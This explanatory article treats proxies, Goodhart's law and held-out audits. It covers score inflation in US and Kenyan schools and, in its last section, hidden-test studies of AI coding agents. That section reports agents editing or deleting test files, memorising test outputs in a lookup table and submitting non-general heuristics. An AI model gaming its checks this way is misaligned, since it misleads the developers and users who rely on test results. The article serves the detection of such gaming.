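# Testing whether an optimized action's effect on a proxy runs through the goal

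## What it means for an effect to run through the goal

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for a goal, which is something people want but find hard to measure. Exam scores stand in for what pupils know, and tumour size stands in for how long a cancer patient will live. Choosing whichever action raises the proxy most can go wrong, because an action can raise exam scores without teaching anybody anything. Education researchers, statisticians and, more recently, people who train AI systems have looked for ways to detect when this has happened.

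A lever is any action, policy or change that someone could use to raise the proxy. The optimizer is whoever or whatever searches among levers and keeps the ones that score best, such as an education ministry trying out teaching schemes or the training procedure that adjusts a language model towards answers that earn higher marks. For the AI case, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses *r\**(*x*, *y*) for how good answer *y* to prompt *x* really is, which nobody observes. The proxy, *r̃*(*x*, *y*), is a reward that developers build from human ratings, ratings by other AI models, or programs that check the answer. The reward is misspecified whenever it does not rank answers in the same order as *r\**. Most proxies are probably misspecified somewhere by that standard, and the damage depends on whether the optimizer finds the answers on which the two rankings disagree.

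### Arrows between proxy and goal

The correlation between proxy and goal is not enough alone to predict what an action will do, because different causes can produce the same correlation. A causal graph distinguishes these causes by using a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. It also assumes that someone can interfere with one mechanism without disrupting the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. Under this assumption, forcing a variable to some value removes the arrows that lead into it, and any variable that changes as a result must lie further along the arrows that lead out.

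Observing a high value is therefore different from setting one. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) uses the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Motivation is a confounder, a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Anyone who simply compares participants with non-participants will credit the programme with jobs that motivated people would have found anyway.

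When the correlation between proxy and goal is causal, either one can cause the other. In the school case the goal causes the proxy, because pupils who know more answer more questions. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden define a test as valid if the attribute it measures exists and variation in that attribute causes variation in the scores. When the proxy causes the goal, it comes earlier and serves to predict the goal. Such a proxy is usually called a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) give the example of a policy maker who changes class sizes hoping to raise earnings decades later, but has only test scores to go on when the decision is due.

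Test scores appear in both examples, so the direction of the arrow depends on the goal. The direction also determines which question to ask. If knowledge causes scores, one can ask how much of a rise in scores came from a rise in knowledge. With a surrogate, one has to ask whether the lever's effect on the goal passes through the proxy. Smaller classes, for example, might raise earnings through self-discipline, which a reading test mostly doesn't measure.

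### Causal Goodhart

Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures into four kinds, building on an earlier list of Garrabrant's. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In extremal Goodhart, extreme values of the proxy can lie where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own aims can game the measure. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer's own intervention breaks the relation between proxy and goal, and it can do so at several places in the causal graph. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skill acts on a shared cause of scores on two tests, and those scores then agree less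 than they did before. An optimizer can also fix a variable that lies between goal and proxy, or set the proxy directly, as a teacher does by altering grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical AI example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, may learn to give credit for length. Optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

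### A school programme that raises scores by ten points

Suppose a school adopts a programme that raises its average exam score by 10 points. The programme adds 2 units of knowledge per pupil, and each unit is worth 2 points on the exam. It also drills pupils in exam technique (how to pace themselves, which answer formats to expect, when to guess), which adds 6 points per pupil regardless of what the pupil knows.

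```
programme → knowledge → score        2 units × 2 points = 4 points
programme → exam drilling → score                         6 points
```

Knowledge is a mediator, meaning a variable on a causal path between a lever and an outcome. The 4 points gained through knowledge are the on-path effect, the part of the lever's effect on the proxy that occurs because the goal changed. The other 6 are the off-path effect, which would occur even if the goal did not change. Drilling is also a mediator, but on a path that does not pass through the goal. The two parts add up to 10 because drilling helps every pupil equally. If it helped well-taught pupils more, splitting the total would take more care.

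Philosophers of causation discuss a similar example. A doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover faster because being treated encourages them. Faster recovery reliably follows treatment, even under experimental control, but the drug itself does not cause it. Because of cases like this, one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that a proper intervention on X affect Y only through X, if at all. By that standard, a programme with an off-path effect is not a proper intervention on knowledge.

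Writers on Goodhart's law disagree about how to classify the drilling arrow, though the label changes neither the arrow nor the practical problem. Mateusz, in *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, uses "regressional" for a lever that affects the measure both directly and through the target, and reserves "causal" for mistakes about the graph, such as pulling a lever that was never upstream of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call the arrow adversarial if teachers took up drilling on their own initiative because someone had offered them a bonus for scores. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, divide the causal cases differently, into confounding, "mirror confounding", and a cascade.

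The example is invented, but something similar happened in Kenya. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer analysed a randomized trial that rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' test scores. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the rewards but not on unrelated exams. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they did hold more test-preparation sessions. J-PAL's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* attributes much of the gain to test-taking technique and cramming. The invented example specifies the division into 4 points and 6, but the Kenyan data include no such division, so real evaluators have to work it out.

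### Three claims that people run together

When the school announces its 10-point rise, a listener might draw any of three conclusions. The first is that the goal rose, meaning pupils know more than they would have without the programme. The second is full mediation, meaning the programme affects scores only through knowledge, so the rise in the goal accounts for the whole rise in the proxy. The third is that the link between them will hold, so a unit of knowledge will still add 2 points if every school adopts the programme or this school doubles the hours.

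In the school as described, the goal rose, but full mediation is false. A ministry that converts the 10 points into knowledge at 2 points per unit will conclude that pupils learned 5 units when they learned only 2. It would also reject a rival programme that taught 3 units with no drilling, because that programme would score only 6 points.

Small changes to the story pull the claims apart in the other directions.

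| Version of the programme | Knowledge | Result | Did the goal rise? | Full mediation? | Will the link hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching and drilling | +2 units per pupil | +10 points | yes | no | yes |
| Drilling only | no change | +6 points | no | no | yes |
| Teaching only; exam answers leak after national adoption | +2 units per pupil in the pilot | +4 points in the pilot | yes | yes | no |
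| Teachers turn to borderline pupils | −4 units across the class | 3 more passes | no | yes | yes |

In the pilot, scores rise only because pupils learn. When the programme goes national, far more people have a stake in the exam, and its answers start to circulate. Pupils who have seen the answers score well whatever they know, so an extra unit of knowledge no longer adds 2 points to their scores. The pilot school's measurements were correct, but they were evidence only about the pilot.

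The borderline version uses the pass rate as the proxy. In a class of ten, teachers concentrate on three pupils just below the pass mark, who each gain a unit of knowledge and pass. The seven stronger pupils get less attention and each lose a unit, but still pass. Every change in the results comes from a change in somebody's knowledge, so full mediation holds, but the class knows less in total. This can happen because the pass rate only counts whether pupils reach the pass mark. If the proxy is the average score instead, and each unit is worth 2 points to every pupil, then a higher score with full mediation guarantees more knowledge on average, which is a good reason to want evidence of full mediation. Full mediation without a higher score doesn't guarantee this, because a worse textbook can lower scores entirely by reducing knowledge.

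"The link" can be read in two ways. The table counts it as holding if knowledge still turns into results at the old rate. A stricter reading requires pupils with a given amount of knowledge to get the same score, on average, with the programme as without it. Any programme with a net off-path effect fails that test, so on the stricter reading, a link that holds implies full mediation. People who disagree about whether a proxy "still works" are sometimes just using different readings.

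A weak correlation between the proxy and the goal can also mislead. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the goal plus a discrepancy, and represents optimization by keeping only cases where *M* exceeds a rising threshold *m*. Suppose *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed, and *G* has twice the variance of *ξ*. The expected goal then grows in proportion to the threshold, at about two-thirds of *m*, while the correlation between *G* and *M* among the remaining cases shrinks towards zero, roughly as 1/*m*. The paper calls this outcome benign because the goal keeps improving even as the proxy gets worse at ranking the cases that remain. Since the proxy is still the goal plus the same discrepancy throughout, a vanishing correlation among top scorers does not show that the mechanism behind the score has changed,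 and it is poor evidence that the goal has stopped rising.

### Which tests bear on which claim

To test whether the goal rose, analysts can use held-out measures, which are second measures of the goal that the optimizer neither sees nor gets any reward for raising, such as the unrelated exams in Kenya. Testing for full mediation requires methods that separate the sources of the 10 points, such as mediation analysis, which estimates the part that came through knowledge, and experiments that close one path (cancel the drilling, keep the teaching) to see what remains. Whether the link will hold depends on conditions nobody has observed yet. Analysts can gather evidence by checking invariance, meaning that the proxy depends on the goal in the same way before and after someone uses the lever, and by comparing the lever with others whose effects on the goal are already known. Athey and colleagues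 make a similar distinction between two assumptions about surrogates. The first is that the lever's effect on the goal passes through the surrogate, and the second is that the relation between surrogate and goal carries over from the data in which analysts learned it.

The ministry uses an exam because measuring a goal such as knowledge directly is often impractical. Often the goal can only be observed too late. In the California job-training experiment that Athey and colleagues reanalyse, observing the long-term effect directly took nine years, while the surrogates they test come from the first six quarters. The optimizer may also not know how to write the goal down, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant have their regulator act on a proxy. Direct measurement can also be too expensive to do at scale. A training procedure scores far more answers than experts could read with care, and a ministry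 comparing forty programmes cannot interview every pupil. It can examine the winning programme more closely, but it will probably do so with another test, and pupils can do better on that test, too, without knowing more.

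## Independent measures of the goal, and what school audits found

A ministry that doubts a 10-point rise in exam scores can give pupils a second test of the same subject, one that their teachers had no reason to prepare them for. The second test is a held-out measure, and the evaluator records scores on both tests before and after the intervention. If exam scores rise much more than scores on the second test, some of the rise probably came from something other than knowledge. Education researchers call the second test an "audit test" and the excess rise in exam scores "score inflation".

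The programme that adds 2 units of knowledge and 6 points' worth of exam drilling raises exam scores by 10 points, since each unit of knowledge is worth 2 points. If a unit is also worth 2 points on the audit, and the drilling doesn't help there, audit scores rise by 4 points. The 6-point gap between the two gains is the off-path effect. More generally, Δ*G* is the change in the goal and *D* is the off-path effect on the exam. A unit of the goal is worth *a* points on the exam and *b* points on the audit, and a share *t* of the off-path effect carries over to the audit.

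```
gain on the exam  = a·ΔG + D
gain on the audit = b·ΔG + t·D
gap               = (a − b)·ΔG + (1 − t)·D
```

The gap is guaranteed to equal *D* only when *a* = *b* and *t* = 0, so the audit has to measure the same goal as the exam. A geography test would show no gain from a maths programme, and an evaluator who used one would count all 10 points as inflation. The optimizer also must not act on the audit. If the ministry announces which second test it will use, teachers can drill for that one too, *t* rises towards 1, and the gap closes without anybody learning more. The audit's errors also have to differ from the exam's, and keeping the audit secret doesn't ensure this. Advice on pacing and guessing helps with almost any multiple-choice test, so a multiple-choice audit picks up part of the drilling effect even if no teacher has heard of it. Finally, the audit has to be precise enough,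 because chance error in either test becomes error in the gap.

Differences in content between the two tests usually make score inflation look larger than it is, while drilling for the audit and errors shared by both tests hide it. Similar gains on both tests are therefore reassuring only if the tests have different weaknesses. A clear gain on the audit is still good evidence that the goal rose, however large the gap between the two gains, provided little of the drilling for the original test carries over to the audit.

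### State exams against the national assessment

Most of the school evidence comes from the United States, where states set their own exams and hold schools responsible for the results. The federal government runs a separate test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples pupils in every state and has few consequences for schools. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, explain that researchers have used NAEP as an audit more than any other test because it covers each subject broadly, it reflects some consensus about what schools should teach, and teachers rarely prepare pupils for it.

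An exam needs an audit once people's jobs depend on it, even if it had a good record before then. Pupils who are good at one part of a subject are usually good at the rest, so a modest sample of questions can represent the whole. That stops being true once teachers concentrate on the sampled parts. The handbook chapter *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) credits Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that validity evidence from low-stakes testing cannot justify using a test for accountability.

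In an early audit, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the extraordinary maths and reading gains on Texas's state exam with the state's NAEP results. Fourth-graders in Texas improved significantly more on NAEP maths than fourth-graders nationally, so at least some of the progress was real. But *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites the Texas work among studies in which state exam gains were two to six times as large as NAEP gains. It also reports that in one state, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) on the state's exam and not at all on NAEP. Several studies also found that poorer, black and Hispanic pupils were catching up on state exams but not on the audits, so the state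 exams gave a misleading picture of who was benefiting as well as of the average gain.

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. He then compared the Texas exam and NAEP item by item to see whether differences between the tests explained the gap. NAEP includes open-response questions and lets pupils use calculators or rulers on many others, but these differences did not account for the faster improvement on the state exam. Differences in the skills and formats that the two tests cover did account for it among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders. So even within one state and one subject, the same kind of gap may have different causes.

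*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the usual view that high stakes cause score inflation. It attributes the inflation to lax test security, whatever the stakes, and argues that the studies linking it to high stakes left out relevant variables. The cause matters a good deal to anyone choosing a remedy but less to an auditor, because a leaked exam paper and a month of drilling both raise scores without raising knowledge, and either can open a gap between the scores and an independent measure of that knowledge.

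### Fifteen years of paired trends

Early comparisons covered selected states and years and mostly ignored the imprecision of both tests. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimated the discrepancy and the imprecision together. They used two-year changes in grade 4 and grade 8 reading and maths scores for the fifty states and Washington DC between 2009 and 2024. They left out 2019 to 2022, which spans three years and the pandemic. They also dropped every period in which a state changed its exam or pass marks. Such changes were common, and between 2013 and 2015 only about one in six state trends remained comparable. This left 628 pairs of changes, with one change in each pair from the state's exam and the other from NAEP.

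The model treats each observed change as a true change plus random error. It uses the typical size of those errors to estimate how much the true changes on the two tests differ on average and how strongly they correlate across states.

State exams showed more progress than NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. That is enough to move a pupil only from the middle of the distribution to roughly the 52nd percentile, though it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation if it continued for a decade. It is also smaller than the 0.08 that Jacob found for four states in the 1990s and Andrew Ho found for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. In the years since 2015, scores moved in opposite directions, with the average state rising by 0.029 on its own exam while NAEP fell by 0.018.

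The correlation between true changes on the two tests was harder to estimate, because nobody publishes the error in linking a state's exam from one year to the next. States link exams by repeating some questions, and the choice of questions makes the link imprecise. Assuming no such error gives a correlation of only 0.58 for the years since 2015. To estimate the error, Reardon and colleagues measured how much a state's changes varied from grade to grade, then subtracted the real variation that NAEP results suggested. Correcting for the remaining variation raised the correlation to between 0.74 and 0.83. States that improve more on their own exams generally improve more on NAEP too.

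The state exam therefore contains a good deal of information about learning, even though it overstates the states' performance on average. The 0.05 isn't a pure measure of off-path effects, because teaching that follows the state's curriculum and coaching would both produce some discrepancy, and the model cannot separate them.

### Why a noisy audit can mislead about a single state

Two-year changes in states' NAEP scores have a reliability of 0.45, meaning that a little under half of the variation in measured changes reflects real differences between states. The rest is mostly due to chance in which pupils took the test. NAEP tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, while state exams reach 95 to 99 percent of pupils.

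The consequences are awkward for anybody who wants to audit one state. The typical error in a NAEP change is 0.047 standard deviations. The true changes themselves differ between states by only about 0.040, and the average discrepancy that the auditor is looking for is also about 0.047. A state with average inflation could easily show no gap at all, and a state with none could show a worrying one. Averaging over hundreds of trends removes most of this noise, which is why the overall figure of 0.05 is trustworthy when the figure for Ohio in a given year might not be. (Noise in a measure of the goal also biases estimates of how much of an effect passed through the goal.)

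reardon and colleagues compared five ways to estimate a state's true NAEP change, using data since 2015. The error here is the root mean squared error, which penalises both bias and noise.

| Estimate | Error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| State exam change at face value | 0.087 |
| State exam change minus the average bias | 0.074 |
| NAEP change as measured | 0.047 |
| State exam change, shrunk towards the NAEP average | 0.033 |
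| Both tests combined | 0.027 |

At face value, the state exam is a much worse guide than NAEP to a state's true change. Subtracting the average bias does not fix this, because states differ in how far their exams depart from NAEP, but shrinking does. The method starts from the average NAEP change and adds only about a quarter of the amount by which the state beat the average on state exams. For example, a state whose exam rose by 0.13 did about 0.10 better than the average state. Adding a quarter of that to the NAEP average of −0.018 gives an estimated true change of just under 0.01. A biased proxy can beat an unbiased audit in a single case because most of the proxy's error can be learned about from other cases and allowed for, while the audit's sampling error is different each time.

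The comparison gives the state exam a slight advantage, because shrinking helps any noisy estimate and NAEP's changes were not shrunk. Even assuming that every state had changed by the NAEP average would give an error of about 0.040, lower than that of NAEP as measured. The variances in the study imply that shrinking NAEP's changes in the same way would give an error of about 0.03, slightly below that of the shrunken state exam. The correction also depends on NAEP, which is needed to estimate the average bias and how heavily to discount a state's result.

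The discount also has to stay the same from one period to the next. Predictions of NAEP changes for 2022 to 2024 that used only earlier data had an error of about 0.03. For 2015 to 2017 and 2017 to 2019, predictions based on the other periods had errors of 0.048 and 0.057, slightly worse than using the NAEP results directly. A ministry with a cheap, precise exam and an expensive, noisy audit probably does best to audit many schools, use the pooled results to estimate how much to trust the exam, and not judge any one school by its own audit result.

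### Putting the audit inside the exam

Separate audit tests have practical problems besides noise. NAEP covers only three grades and is not given every year. It also uses its own scale, so its points are not equivalent to points on the state exam. Schools may exclude different pupils from the two tests, and those exclusions may change over time. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, which are high-stakes exams that include some audit questions.

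Designing those questions requires knowing how an exam becomes coachable. Koretz and Béguin describe a score as a function of many performance elements, meaning anything a pupil can do that affects the score or matters to the people who use it. If the score is *ζ* = *f*(*π*₁, *π*₂, …), element *i* has the test weight ∂*ζ*/∂*πᵢ*, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element improves slightly. Each element also has an inference weight, which reflects how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw from the score. Some elements matter but never appear on the exam, while others, such as skill with a particular question format, affect the score but have an inference weight of zero.

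Teachers can exploit a mismatch between the weights in two ways, coaching and reallocation. Coaching targets details that don't matter in themselves. For example, American exams usually set Pythagoras problems with whole-number answers, so one preparation book tells pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil can then get the question right without understanding the theorem. Reallocation moves lessons from topics the exam leaves out to topics it covers. Pupils learn more of the tested topics, but the score no longer represents the whole subject. Reallocation is hard to classify as on-path or off-path, because every extra point comes from knowledge, but knowledge overall can fall while the proxy rises, as with the teachers who turned to borderline pupils.

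An audit question tests important material but departs from the exam's usual patterns. To detect coaching on Pythagoras, it could be a calculator question whose answer is not a whole number. To detect reallocation, it would cover a topic in the curriculum that the exam has never tested. If pupils do well on ordinary questions and poorly on audit questions, and the gap widens over the years, score inflation is a likely explanation.

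It is hard to decide when to introduce the audit questions. If they are included from the first year, before anybody has coached pupils, the examiners can measure how hard they are compared with ordinary questions and notice any later divergence. But in the first year nobody knows which recurring features of the exam teachers will discover, and the audit questions become familiar over time. Waiting a few years lets the designers study old papers and preparation books. By then, though, pupils may have practised the kinds of questions that link one year's scale to the next. Those questions will look easier, and the linking procedure will count this as improved ability, which builds the inflation into the scale. Nobody can then tell whether audit questions are harder because pupils lack coaching on them or because they were always harder.

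Koretz and Béguin set out five designs for using audit questions. One includes a fixed set from the start, and another prepares several sets at the start and rotates them. A third adds audit questions later, and a fourth combines early and late ones. In the fifth, pupils somewhere without the high-stakes exam take both audit and exam questions, which shows how the difficulty of the two compares when nobody has coached for either. This design needs the cooperation of schools that gain nothing from it, and it assumes that the comparison holds for pupils in both places.

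If the audit questions come late and no outside schools will help, evaluators can still check whether the gap is larger where the temptation to coach is stronger. An earlier Kentucky study described by Koretz and Béguin compared results on new and reused exam questions. In three of four maths comparisons, schools with faster-rising scores did somewhat worse on the new questions relative to the old. There was no such pattern in reading.

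### The New York pilots

The first trials took place in New York, where score inflation was already well known. Over the first three years of the state's testing programme, eighth-grade maths scores rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. Senior education officials publicly called the results misleading and promised less predictable exams. The state also let Koretz and colleagues test whether audit questions would detect the known inflation.

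They ran three studies on maths exams in grades 4, 7 and 8. In the first, they put six audit questions into each version of a field test, which the state gave to random samples of pupils to try out new material. In the second, they put up to four audit questions in each version of the real exam. The third was unplanned. The state lengthened its exams and added questions on parts of the curriculum it had never tested, and the researchers treated the added questions as the audit.

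All of the audit questions arrived late, so the team compared groups of pupils. It focused mainly on pupils who had scored up to three points below the "Proficient" mark the year before, because a school gains most by lifting these pupils over it. In grade 4, the gap between performance on ordinary and audit questions was significantly larger for these pupils than for others in all seven versions the team retained. The pattern for poverty was weaker and less consistent. In the third study, which had the most statistical power, the effect of a pupil's own poverty was about a third as large as the effect of being just below the mark.

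Other results were much less encouraging. Most of the grade 7 audit questions were barely harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests they didn't work as audits. In one grade of the third study, the whole exam seems to have become less predictable, so the audit questions no longer differed enough from the rest to reveal anything. The scores were also extremely noisy, because a pupil's answers to a handful of questions are a poor measure of what they know. The team kept any version in which the gap had a reliability of at least 0.05, so in the worst of these around 95 percent of the variation between pupils was noise. Since noise makes real patterns hard to find, the consistent grade 4 result is more impressive.

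That result assumes that, without coaching, the gap would have been the same for pupils near the mark as for everyone else. The researchers argue that many of their audit questions differed from ordinary ones only in incidental ways, so there is no obvious reason for the gap to differ. This seems reasonable for those questions. It is less certain for questions on wholly new topics, because the strongest pupils may get nearly everything right on both parts of an exam, which would narrow their gap even without coaching.

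### What else could explain a gap

Defenders of a high-stakes exam can object that the two tests cover different things. In 2001 the board that oversees NAEP asked a panel how to use NAEP to check state results under a new federal accountability law. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state exam, and that discrepancies were worrying only if differences between the tests could not explain them. Koretz and Béguin reply that this confuses the exam with its purpose. If pupils can do algebra only when it comes in the state's usual format, the format explains the gap, but the scores will still mislead parents and employers about how well those pupils know algebra.

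How well this reply works depends on the goal. Score gains that come from learning a question format are inflation, because learning the format isn't a goal of schooling. But if a state has chosen to teach statistics before geometry, a national test heavy in geometry will understate what its pupils have gained, and calling the difference inflation would be unfair. Jacob's fourth-grade result falls between these cases, because skills and format together explained the gap. The dispute can end only after someone writes down what the scores should mean, preferably before seeing the results.

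Pupils may also not try on an audit test that has no consequences for them. If their effort is equally low every year, it lowers audit scores by about the same amount each time and doesn't affect the trend, but a change in effort does. Putting audit questions inside the real exam largely avoids this problem, as long as pupils can't tell which ones they are. New York's field test was open to this objection, but the other two studies were not.

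Incomplete transfer is harder to deal with. Pupils rarely show everything they have learned on a different test, so *b* is often smaller than *a* even when both tests are good. Suppose only three-quarters of the new knowledge in the invented school shows up on the audit. Audit scores then rise by 3 points instead of 4, and the evaluator estimates the off-path effect at 7 points instead of 6. A programme with no drilling would still show a gap of 1 point. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, therefore consider a simple comparison of trends useful only when the disparity is very large.

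The early audits often met that standard. Incomplete transfer alone could explain New York's gap only if NAEP failed to capture about six-sevenths of what eighth-graders had learned. The recent average of 0.05 is small enough to leave much more room for doubt. Incomplete transfer can shrink a gain but cannot by itself turn it into a loss, so it does not fully explain why NAEP scores fell slightly while state scores rose. Reallocation could explain the drop if teachers took time away from topics that only NAEP covers.

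For smaller gaps, Koretz and Hamilton recommend finding out which skills improved and checking them against what people conclude from the scores. That requires knowing what teachers changed to raise the scores. In their pilot survey, the most promising way to find this out was to show teachers questions from the state's exam and other tests while asking about their teaching.

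## Held-out tests for AI systems

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. They usually try to pass a set of automated tests, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the output. The share of tests passed is the proxy, and the goal is a program that does what its user wanted. A developer who doubts the proxy can do what school auditors do and hide some of the tests from the agent.

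No program can check whether a summary or a piece of advice is good, so for such tasks developers often optimize against a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Researchers then use a larger "gold" reward model as the held-out measure. In both settings they are mostly looking for reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The term describes what a system does, so it doesn't match the off-path effect exactly. An agent that tampers with its tests and then hands in a correct program has hacked, even though the program would have passed anyway.

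### What a hidden-test failure means

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tested AI agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems. They gave each agent ten minutes and a folder with the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit everything in the folder, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or rewrite the script. The researchers held back a random 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

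The researchers tested three agents from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because their tests accept only one of several correct answers or break the problem's own rules. For the other 145 problems, the agents made 435 submissions, which the researchers sorted by test result and by what the code did. The table below shows counts converted from the percentages they published for each agent. The numbers in brackets are for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, in that order.

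| What the agent did | Passed all tests | Passed visible, failed hidden | Failed visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 (61, 112, 85) | 4 (2, 1, 1) | 132 (49, 30, 53) |
| Reward hack | 1 (0, 0, 1) | 2 (1, 1, 0) | 2 (2, 0, 0) |
| Other misaligned behaviour | 8 (3, 0, 5) | 3 (3, 0, 0) | 25 (24, 1, 0) |
| Total | 267 (64, 112, 91) | 9 (6, 2, 1) | 159 (75, 31, 53) |

The "other" row is mostly heuristic solutions, which work for many inputs without solving the problem in general. For example, a program might search exhaustively when the input is small and always output 0 when it is large.

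Nine submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four were honest mistakes: three programs were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test. The other five were shortcuts (two hacks and three heuristics), so a hidden-test failure indicated a shortcut only slightly more than half the time.

The opposite error was rarer. Of the 267 submissions that passed every test, nine were labeled as hacking or misalignment. Six of these were correct programs by Gemini CLI, which had edited the test script in one case and deleted test files in the others. The other three, about one in ninety of the passing submissions, were heuristics by Claude Code that did not solve the problem in general. The true number could be higher because the reviewers read the submissions that at least one detector had flagged and only spot-checked the rest.

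Eight programs that passed the visible tests were not general solutions, and five of them failed a hidden test. Of the other 268 programs that passed the visible tests, only four failed one. The hidden tests separate the two groups well, but a failure doesn't reliably show that a program took a shortcut, because shortcuts were so rare. On the nine ambiguous problems, where hacking was common, all five hidden-test failures were hacks, and three other hacks passed every test. To interpret a failure, an evaluator needs some idea of how often the agent cheats.

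### Asking a model to read the code

Gabor and colleagues also had a language model classify each finished program's approach as legitimate, heuristic or hacking. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program by Codex or Claude Code and missed no hacks that the reviewers knew of. The hidden tests did worse on the same two agents, failing three legitimate programs and passing three heuristic ones.

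Unlike a hidden test, the judge can see how a program gets its answers. A slow algorithm and a table of memorised outputs may both fail a hidden test, but their code looks very different. But the judge does not measure whether a program achieves the goal, so it can correctly clear a legitimate program that doesn't work, as the 132 legitimate attempts that failed the visible tests illustrate.

The comparison also somewhat favors the judge. The judges' flags helped determine which programs the reviewers read, so a program that fooled every judge and passed every test would probably have counted as legitimate. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other teams have had less success with judges, which did substantially worse on real software projects than on contest problems. Hidden tests are cheaper to run, and an agent can't change their results by putting persuasive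 text in its code, as it can with a judge.

### Gaps that grow with the size of the program

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied hidden tests to much larger jobs. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for instance, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test may need all three in a single query. The researchers measure reward hacking by the difference in pass rates:

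```
gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests
```

The specification requires every combination in the hidden tests, and a reference program passes both the visible and hidden sets. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a program that meets the specification would show no gap between the two, and that any positive gap reflects an agent gaming the visible tests.

The agents almost always scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. According to the abstract, the gap between the two grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In the body of the paper, the figure is about 27 points and refers to the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines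 and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines.

Giving the agents more steps to improve their programs didn't close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. An earlier study by the same team, which the paper reprints, found something similar for programs that run on graphics chips. The agents tried to speed up one component, and the evaluators measured whether a whole AI model then trained faster. The share of tasks with a faster component exceeded the share with faster training by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. Some of that difference may not come from gaming the test, since a real speedup to a small component can leave the model's total training time almost unchanged.

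The C compiler task produced the clearest case of hacking. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output, which earned 97 percent on the visible tests and 0 percent on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

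### Why inability can look like gaming

Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most problems came from features that worked alone but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, and they say the agent was not deliberately hacking. They also found larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores for models that did worse on a general knowledge test, which suggests that the gap partly measures lack of skill.

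Ordinary debugging can produce this pattern. Suppose a strong model's first draft has 10 bugs and a weak model's has 40, and the visible tests expose half of the bugs in each. If both models fix every exposed bug, both programs pass all the visible tests, but the strong model's program still has 5 bugs that the hidden tests could detect and the weak model's has 20. The weak model has the larger gap, although neither has gamed anything. Long programs usually start with more bugs, so the gap would also grow with program size. In the terms of the school audits, each real improvement raises the visible test score more than the hidden one.

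Further results in *SpecBench* support this reading. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should have narrowed the gap if the agents had merely lacked a reason to make features work together. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are simply hard to get right.

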